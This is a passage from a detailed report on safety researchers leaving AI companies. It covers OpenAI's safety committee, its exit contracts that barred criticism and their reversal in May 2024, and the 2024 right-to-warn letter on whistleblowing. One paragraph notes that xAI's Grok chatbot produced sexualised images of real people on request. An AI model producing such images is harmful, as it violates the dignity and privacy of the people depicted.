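The original committee was a modest practical change. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes, and the company promised to publish the recommendations it adopted. But the committee could only advise, and Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's place on it was likely to draw scrutiny after what Leike had said about the company's leadership. The five employees on the committee, including Schulman and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worked for Altman.

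The departures were probably a significant reason OpenAI formed the committee. Fung links the two in *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*, and they were only eleven days apart. OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that it had just started training its next major model and welcomed debate at an important moment. That could also be true, since a company that is building a stronger model and has just lost its safety leaders has two reasons to show that somebody is in charge of safety. But Leike had asked for people and computing power, so the committee was a poor match for what he wanted.

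OpenAI went further in September 2024. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it said the committee would become independent, under Kolter, and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, also described its powers as growing. By then the committee had reviewed the safety tests for a model called o1, but OpenAI had already released a preview of that model, so the review did not show the committee stopping anything. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated that the committee could delay releases.

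OpenAI had made these rules for itself and could still have dropped them, as Google dropped its weapons pledge that same month. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, strengthened them by setting terms for the committee during her review of OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* gives the text, under which the committee must stay with the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and can require safety measures up to and including halting a release. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board.

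Those terms give the committee's formal power the highest grade on the scale, because a state official has put it on record and it was still operating a year later. The grade does not measure how often the committee uses that power. The resignations of May 2024 can account for only a small part of this result, because Jennings had legal authority over the restructuring, which the departing researchers never had, and many other people were pressing for conditions.

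Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as a former employee who had since advised the US government on AI safety. The article says he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, specifies that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was hardly more reassuring than Leike had been. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these figures were only his own beliefs. Christiano sits on a committee that can stop a release, whereas Leike had led a team that had to ask executives for chips. Christiano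 joined because he thought OpenAI could lower the risk if it rose to the occasion, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

### Did the departures weaken safety work?

OpenAI lost research capacity. Experienced people left, and those who stayed no longer had their own leader to argue for their budget.

In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical but was willing to consider the benefits of moving safety researchers into the wider research division. A separate team can easily spend years on papers that nobody building the models reads. Researchers who work alongside the builders are more likely to get their methods used, but they also take on the builders' deadlines.

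Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave from academia who worked on the team, took a fairly generous view of OpenAI. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had never come across a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, and that his colleagues had struck him as earnest about the mission. As a temporary contractor he had no equity to protect, and as far as he knew he had signed no non-disparagement agreement, so he could speak more freely than most. He admitted that he had mainly met people who already cared about safety, and he thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. His account is compatible with what Kahn's sources said, because an executive can sincerely believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still repeatedly give the chips to the next product.

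Much of the damage came before the resignations and drove people out. Executives were refusing the team's requests while Leike was still there, and if he had stayed, he would probably have kept leading a team without enough computing power. The wider field lost less than OpenAI did, because Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

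The argument that the departures raised the standing of safety rests mostly on the committee. Employees do now appeal to it. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other oversight bodies. The committee can block a release, but it does not replace researchers who can work out how to make the model safe, and its published powers do not let it give them a fifth of the company's chips. Altman did not sound persuaded by the resignations. According to Tech Brew, he told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were out of step with much traditional thinking about AI safety, though he said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

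On balance, OpenAI's oversight of releases became stronger after May 2024, but the long-range safety research that Leike had mostly been asking for became weaker.

### Departures that changed little

The May 2024 resignations are famous partly because something followed them. Many later ones had no visible effect on the company.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, mostly because he wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI, any other leading AI company, nor the world was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. OpenAI said it supported his decision. The only visible result inside the company was that it lost another safety team, Brundage's AGI Readiness team, which it split up among other parts of the company. Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes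 independent audits of AI developers.

OpenAI appears to have set up a third team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024, and had disbanded it by February 2026. OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*) that the members had moved to other roles. Superalignment had lasted ten months and Mission Alignment less than a year and a half. OpenAI kept many of the people each time, so some of the work may well have continued. But outsiders can check on a team that keeps its name and budget much more easily than on a few dozen researchers scattered around a large company.

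Steven Adler, who had worked on testing OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities, left in late 2024 and explained his decision on X in January 2025. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, since even a company that wanted to be careful might speed up to keep pace with rivals that cut corners. OpenAI announced no change in response. No company could have ended the race by itself, but OpenAI could have taken up Adler's suggestion that AI developers be candid about the regulation they needed.

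Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons in an essay for The New York Times. Users had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they had said, whatever rules it set at the start. She did not object to all advertising, and she suggested alternatives, such as charging business customers more to subsidise free access, or giving an independent body binding authority over the use of people's data. OpenAI, which had already said that advertisers would not see users' conversations or influence ChatGPT's answers, went ahead with the tests.

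That same week Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both for the company and for himself. But he named no decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse, and said he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Seven months later, Jacob Coxon made a more direct accusation against the company. He resigned over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

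Two cofounders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also left that week in February, by which time half of the original twelve had gone. Neither complained publicly about safety, but former employees did complain anonymously to The Verge, and one called safety a "dead" organisation at xAI. The company's chatbot, Grok, had recently been producing sexualised images of real people on request. Musk answered such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job and did not belong in a separate department, a blunter version of the case for breaking up Superalignment. The February exits cannot explain xAI's restrictions on Grok's image tool, which came in January, after regulators in several countries had intervened.

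Some of these complaints were too general for a company to act on. Sharma's letter made no request that Anthropic could have granted, and Adler's warning was about the whole industry. Hitzig's case shows that specific proposals are not enough either. She gave OpenAI workable alternatives, but they would have reduced its revenue or control, and once she had resigned she could no longer put pressure on the company by withholding her work.

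Leike had also given up his leverage by the time he spoke out, and he never got the computing power. But he had advantages that the later critics lacked: a cofounder left the same day, several colleagues had already left, and his thread appeared the same week reporters revealed what OpenAI made departing employees sign.

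## OpenAI's exit contracts and their reversal, May 2024

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped most of these terms within six days, but it never gave Leike's team the computing power it had pledged.

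### How the contracts worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity issued through a holding company. Anyone who left received a separation letter giving them 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested units. Employees had tended to assume that vested units were theirs to keep.

A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and many companies ask for one in return for severance pay. An employee who noticed the term when she joined OpenAI would have had little reason to worry about it. OpenAI's version also restricted what she could say in future, which she would have learned only when she left. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Piper reported that it forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

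*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post of 30 May 2024 on the forum LessWrong, quotes the contract, which banned "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Those who signed had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit in the quoted clause.

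The contract also barred former employees from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its investors, suppliers and staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* read this clause as covering almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was meant only to stop people stealing the company's business relationships. Hilton's reading seems more likely, but someone deciding whether to publish a critical article could not have been sure it was right.

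People who leave a company can normally still criticize it publicly, but OpenAI's exit contract prohibited this. Because of the secrecy clause, current employees didn't know what they would have to sign, and outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for contentment.

OpenAI sometimes gave people much less than 60 days to sign. Piper's second report, which AllSides reposted in part as *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), drew on hundreds of pages of documents. In two cases she reviewed, the exit paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". The deadline left employees very little time to find an employment lawyer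 and decide whether to risk millions of dollars.

Most people signed the exit contract. One man declined and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". That would have left him with no ordinary way to sell his units, but OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

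OpenAI relied on the holding company's incorporation documents for both threats. Under these documents, a departing employee who did not sign a release within 60 days lost her vested units. The company could also cut a dismissed employee's units to zero, and it had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law whether any of this was standard. Business Insider quotes one of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

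The agreement may not have been enforceable. A contract generally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI gave departing employees only equity they had already earned. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI before leading research at METR, commented on the LessWrong post that she had signed the release and now understood from legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. But an employee might have had to go to court to find out, with much of her wealth at stake, so the threat could work even if it was legally weak.

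### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign the exit contract when he left in April 2024. TIME reported that he stood to lose about $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with about $350,000 or less.

If he had signed, he would have kept his $2 million in units and the chance to sell them at a later tender offer, but he would have had to give up criticising OpenAI for life. If he had refused and OpenAI had cancelled the units, his family would have had $350,000. If he had refused and OpenAI had let him keep the units but excluded him from every sale, his family would still have had $2.35 million on paper but could have spent only $350,000 of it.

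The threat could be effective without being very credible. If Kokotajlo had thought there was only a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry it out, refusing would still have had an expected cost of $200,000. Most people would pay more than that to avoid a 10% risk of losing nearly everything they own.

In return, Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise OpenAI based on public information and his own opinions. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could not reveal what he had learned inside the company. At the time he wasn't sure what he wanted to say, or whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

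Kokotajlo may not have been the only person to refuse. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either did not sign the agreement or never received it. Kokotajlo confirmed publicly that he had given up a large sum to avoid signing, which made it much harder for OpenAI to dismiss the story as a rumour. He probably kept the equity in the end, since OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed.

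### Six days in May

OpenAI did not respond to Piper before she published her first report on Friday 17 May. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

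Altman was more forthcoming on Saturday. He wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", but admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He said that OpenAI had never used the provision, that he had not known about it and should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He also said that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. He offered to fix old agreements for any former employees who were worried and contacted him, which meant that people who wanted to be free to criticise Altman would first have had to ask him.

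Piper's sources said the report caused an uproar inside OpenAI. In a message that was also leaked to Piper, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for its having lasted so long.

Meanwhile, Piper was reading the equity clauses in the holding company's incorporation documents. When she scrolled down to see who had approved them, she found that Altman had signed the page three times.

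Her second report appeared on Wednesday 22 May, with copies of key documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people who had recently left OpenAI, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day demand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signatures on the incorporation documents were dated 10 April 2023.

Bloomberg reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at that day's regular staff meeting. By the evening OpenAI had sent Piper a much fuller statement. The company said it had told employees that day about changes to its departure process. It was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. It said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

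OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, promising not to cancel any vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also notified current staff.

### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

The apology on 18 May was mainly about the equity. Over the next four days OpenAI went considerably further, but it kept several ways to restrain former employees.

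| Term | Position after 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | OpenAI promised not to do it, whether or not the person had signed |
| Non-disparagement clause in new standard exit paperwork | Removed |
| Existing clause that bound only the employee | OpenAI released former employees or said that it did not intend to enforce the clause |
| Existing mutual clause | Still in force |
| Duty to keep company information confidential | Still in force |
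| Ban on revealing the exit agreement | Unclear, because the wording of the messages varied |
| Power to decide who may sell in a tender offer | Not given up |

The exception for mutual non-disparagement clauses was reasonable, because an employee may value the company's promise, and the company cannot fairly cancel it on its own. But senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such clauses, and they often know the most. Piper believed that the exception applied to Sutskever and probably to the former OpenAI leaders who had founded Anthropic.

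The confidentiality terms had a wider effect, because nearly everything an insider knows about unreleased models or internal safety tests is confidential. These terms were later the subject of a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates how companies treat people who report wrongdoing to it.

In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, former employees compared the messages OpenAI had sent them. One version stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which presumably covered the whole document, including the ban on revealing it. Another released the recipient only from the non-disparagement provision and the non-solicitation provision, which barred recruiting former colleagues. Barnes pointed out that, under the original agreement, only a document signed by both parties could change its terms, and OpenAI had sent her an informal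 email.

This risk was probably more theoretical than practical. Suing a former employee over a promise that OpenAI had publicly told people to disregard would have hurt the company, at least in public opinion. But a statement that a company does not intend to enforce a contract is weaker than a signed release, which OpenAI could easily have sent to everyone.

### Were former employees free to speak?

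*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found that only five had publicly reported being free of them. To find out about the rest, it suggested that former employees who were not bound say so, which would make the silence of the others more conspicuous. The proposal resembles a "warrant canary", a notice some internet companies publish saying that they have never received a secret government demand for data, and take down if they receive one.

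The post raised particular concern about people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI companies. Among them was Paul Christiano, who then led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and would join OpenAI's board committee in 2026. The post did not show that Christiano had signed anything, but argued that the public had no way of knowing whether he had. Hilton objected that criticising AI companies was not really part of these people's jobs, but agreed that OpenAI's wide use of the agreements had been highly inappropriate.

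Piper joined the discussion and said she was quite confident that OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all told her later that the company had released them, as did many others. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, except people with mutual clauses. OpenAI had been less reliable about contacting people who signed before 2019, but it had released everyone she knew of who emailed its human resources department.

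Former employees also had ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Hilton, who confirmed his own release, thought that most people did not want to attach their names to a controversy and that some feared other retaliation. Another former employee wanted to announce the news but realised that he might still be barred from mentioning the agreement, so he first asked OpenAI for permission, and got it. Piper's account is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI mostly kept its word, and the low number of public confirmations is only weak evidence to the contrary, given these reasons for silence.

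Former employees' later actions are even better evidence. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal court to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity", according to Fortune (2025). That statement would clearly have breached the old non-disparagement clause. Markov might have spoken out anyway, as Kokotajlo was prepared to, but doing so a year earlier could have put all his vested equity at risk.

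Access to tender offers was less settled. When Piper asked whether OpenAI would use that access against former employees, a spokesperson said that they had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The spokesperson made no promise about critics or people who had refused to sign, though the answer might reassure those who had joined a competitor. Piper urged the company to commit to excluding nobody for criticizing it or refusing to sign. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would let current and former employees take part in its sales on equal terms.

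Even on equal terms, a former employee's wealth can remain tied to the company for years. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company. He said his locked-up units were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and that he was stressed about what would happen to them and was trying not to think about them. Ho did not accuse OpenAI of keeping him out of a sale, but someone in his position has a financial reason not to harm the company, whatever his contract allows him to say.

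Barnes doubted that the non-disparagement clause had been the main thing keeping people quiet. She had never thought about losing her equity, and had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies held people back far more. Companies can stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers also stay quiet because they want outsiders to see them as neutral experts. The May 2024 reversal left these other pressures largely unchanged.

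### What Altman knew

Altman's statement that he "did not know this was happening" is hard to reconcile with his signatures. Business Insider also reported that the documents cast doubt on his claim. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked whether there was a contradiction.

Chief executives sign many long legal documents, and the provision was about four years old by April 2023, so Altman could have signed the documents without noticing it. He could also have known that the company had the power to cancel equity but not how its staff were using that power in conversations with people who were leaving, in which case his apology would be true in a narrow sense.

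That explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's leadership as a whole. The separation letter, which Kwon had signed, stated the threat plainly. The agreement that Lightcap signed listed vested equity as what the employee would receive in return. The company also kept using the old terms after it says it caught the mistake. Kwon wrote that this happened around the third week of April, but Piper found exit documents with the old terms dated 29 April, again signed by Lightcap. The lawyers may have been slow to produce new paperwork, but the company could have stopped sending out the old version in the meantime.

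Fortune (2025) reports that Markov also accused Altman, in a court declaration, of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and was involved. Markov had left OpenAI and was working for a competitor by then, and his declaration is not independent proof of what Altman knew. On the public evidence, Altman had approved the powers, whether or not he had read them, and his apology did not mention that. The second report was more damaging than the first because it let staff see Altman's signature by Wednesday, which made it harder for him to present the contracts as an oversight by others, as he could on Saturday.

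### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used similar clauses, although under much less pressure. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied in July that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had later recognised that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people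 who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. A former employee disagreed, saying his agreement had been very explicit that he could not discuss its existence or terms. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and repeated that everyone could now talk about theirs. The former employee later said Anthropic had released him from his agreement entirely.

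The two companies' contracts differed mainly in what a person lost by refusing to sign. Companies typically offer severance pay, often a few weeks' or months' salary, to people they dismiss or lay off. Someone who turns it down gives up money she has not yet earned. At OpenAI, she risked losing pay for work she had already done, perhaps years of it. But as Habryka pointed out, a secret promise not to criticise a company has much the same effect on public knowledge however the company obtains it.

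OpenAI had released most former employees from non-disparagement altogether, while Anthropic's general promise covered only concerns about safety. Someone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic and wanted to criticise its business practices would still have needed an individual release. But Anthropic explicitly allowed everyone to disclose that they had signed, which some of OpenAI's messages had not done.

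Anthropic says it began changing its paperwork nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former employees. The OpenAI scandal probably prompted the change, or at least its timing. But Anthropic made the change public only after Habryka's post, and people who had already signed needed to know they were free to speak.

### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities and Piper's first report on its exit contracts became public on the same day, and OpenAI's executives faced the same angry staff and reporters over both. By the following Thursday they had rewritten the exit contracts, but they had made no measurable concession on computing power.

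Critics of the contracts could ask OpenAI to delete a particular clause, and anyone who later received the exit paperwork could check whether the company had done so. Leike's complaint was broader, and executives could agree with it without committing to anything.

The critics also had proof. OpenAI responded to the first report by saying that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and its critics could not easily show how much pressure it had put on people until the letters and emails leaked. By contrast, the evidence about Superalignment's computing power came from anonymous sources.

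Promising not to cancel units also cost OpenAI no money, since by its own account it had never cancelled any. The clause had been valuable only as a deterrent, and it worked best while few people knew about it. As Hilton noted, trying to enforce the terms after Vox had published them would have caused a second scandal. Keeping them could also have put off new recruits, who now knew to ask about them.

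Finally, the contracts threatened OpenAI's current staff, since all of them would eventually leave. An engineer with no strong opinion about the risks of AI could still be furious to learn that the company might take back several years of her pay, so the complaint drew support from far beyond the safety researchers. Financial interests had also helped to unite the staff behind Altman in November 2023, through the tender offer, but this time they aligned the staff with the company's critics.

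OpenAI says it moved quickly because it had already started to fix the paperwork. That may be partly true of the forms for future leavers, but it does not explain the release of former employees. On 18 May Altman was still inviting worried individuals to get in touch, and the company did not announce a general release until four days later, on the day of the second report and the staff meeting. Customers and lawmakers, who complicate most other cases, played no visible part before 23 May. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes a public backlash, which grew out of the same reporting.

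Former employees therefore deserve much of the credit. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, and others handed over documents they had promised to keep secret. They also needed a journalist, because the secrecy clause had kept staff from learning about the terms in ordinary conversation. Piper checked the documents and kept asking questions after OpenAI's first denial. The influence of current employees is harder to measure, because the staff meeting and the second report fell on the same day. Current employees very likely made the reversal faster and broader, since Altman could have waited for reporters to lose interest but had to face his own staff every week.

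On the five-grade scale, the removal of the clause and the release of most former employees earn the highest grade. Journalists saw the message, former employees confirmed that it applied to them, and some of them were opposing the company in court a year later. The demand for equal access to tender offers was less successful in May, when OpenAI said only that it expected its past practice to continue.

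## The right-to-warn letter of June 2024 and what companies did about its four demands

OpenAI's reversal freed most former employees to criticise the company, but it gave current staff no new way to raise concerns. Twelve days later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo helped organise it. The signatories asked every company building advanced AI for much more than OpenAI had just conceded.

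### Why the signatories wanted protection

The signatories said AI companies held private information about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks, but had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They did not trust all of the companies to share it voluntarily, because effective oversight could cost the companies money. They also doubted that unusual corporate structures, presumably including OpenAI's nonprofit board, could overcome that incentive.

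Until governments could oversee the companies properly, employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company itself, which might be failing to deal with those concerns.

Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Suppose an engineer learns that her company will release a model after only two days of testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Unless a law requires more testing, those protections would not cover her if she reported it.

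The signatories called worries like hers "risk-related" but did not define the term. The dangers they listed ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so almost any serious concern about the technology might qualify.

### Who signed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at the company. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name.

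No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name. The signatories said that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, and the anonymous signatures are consistent with that, although people also avoid publicity for other reasons.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and Russell had co-written a standard AI textbook. They could speak with authority about the risks of AI but not about working conditions at OpenAI.

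The thirteen people who signed the letter relied on publicity because they were too few to threaten a company with mass resignation, as 747 OpenAI employees had in November 2023. The letter first appeared in a New York Times article, according to VentureBeat.

### The four demands

In their first demand, the signatories asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover barring a critic from a tender offer as well as cancelling her equity. The demand would still let a company forbid former employees to complain about other matters, such as its pay or the quality of its products.

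The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to report risk-related concerns to the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Because the anonymity had to be verifiable, a company's promise not to look up who sent a report would not be enough. Someone outside the company might, for example, inspect the system and confirm that it could not identify the sender.

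The demand for "a culture of open criticism" would let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public as well, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. The engineer in the example could write that her company was testing its models too hastily, but not publish the model's design.

Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. They said that once a company had an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with all three recipients, employees should use it first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public. In either case, employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

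Under these terms, an engineer whose company had no such process could take the test results straight to a newspaper. If the company then set one up, her colleagues would have to try it before doing the same. Companies could greatly reduce the risk of public disclosures by building a good reporting process. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, or how long an employee had to wait before concluding that it had failed.

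### The first replies

An OpenAI spokesperson responded the same day, saying that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the Safety and Security Committee it had announced a week earlier. This response counts as a statement on the five-grade scale, and it implied that OpenAI already had the channels it needed.

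Anthropic came closest to a reply with McCandlish's promise in July about people who raised safety concerns, but he was answering Habryka's post, not the letter. Google DeepMind was quieter still, although two of the signatories had worked there. Around the end of 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, did not respond when a journalist asked whether it would publish a whistleblowing policy for AI, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

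Some observers thought the signatories had surprisingly little to reveal. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions.

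The signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. That is plausible, but someone with nothing alarming to report could say the same, so the letter was weak evidence that any company was hiding a serious danger. It was a better argument for changing the rules, because employees need a safe way to report dangers to be in place before they discover one. Newton agreed that employees should be able to talk about the risks they see.

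### Where five companies stood by 2026

Two nonprofits have done most of the outside checking. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI companies and grades their safety practices. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which started in Berlin in 2024, supports insiders who want to raise concerns, and it campaigns for companies to publish their policies.

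The table draws on the companies' published policies, the survey answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Where the table reports that a company "says" something, the company's statement is the only public evidence for it.

| Company | Bans on criticism over AI risk | Anonymous reporting | Published policy | Protection for going public as a last resort |
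|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped, except in mutual agreements | Hotline run by its compliance team | Yes, since October 2024 | None in the policy, except where EU law applies |
| Anthropic | Says it has none | Through an outside platform | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Said yes in 2025, but scored 0 in the 2026 index |
| Google DeepMind | Says its agreements restrict only public disclosure | Says it has a protected channel | Only Google's general code of conduct | Says yes |
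| Meta | Enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director | General hotline, with a channel for AI risks in development | Only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | Scored 0 in the 2026 index |
| xAI | No answer | Says it allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical safeguards | No | Says it protects reports to regulators only |

### Freedom to criticise

OpenAI had largely met the demand on non-disparagement before the letter appeared, and it has since told the Future of Life Institute that the change remains in force. OpenAI's confidentiality clauses can still prevent some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators.

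Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, is the sharpest contrast. After she wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Wynn-Williams was not an AI researcher, and the signatories' demand covered only risk-related criticism, so it might not have protected her. But her case may still discourage AI researchers at Meta from speaking out.

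### OpenAI's hotline

OpenAI (2026) says it launched its hotline, the "Integrity Line", in April 2024, two months before the letter, so the hotline cannot have been a response to it. The four current employees who signed the letter presumably didn't think the hotline was enough.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024), the first such policy the company published, committed it to investigating alleged breaches of the law or of its own rules. The policy referred complaints about product launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them. A researcher who thought a launch was lawful but dangerous could therefore have had her complaint sent to the people running it. The letter's signatories had identified the same gap in whistleblower law.

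OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) narrows this gap. It has a separate category for "AI safety concerns", defined as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm its customers, other people or society. Employees can report these anonymously, even if no one has broken a rule. The compliance team reviews each concern with experts and can then pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

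However, the compliance team decides whether a concern reaches the board, while the signatories wanted employees to be able to take concerns to the board themselves. OpenAI also states that the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Reviewers try to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the review can end there, even if the decision is bad.

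The deadlines are also weaker than they appear. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it lists both commitments under the heading of misconduct. Someone who reports a safety concern anonymously can expect to be told once the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for that.

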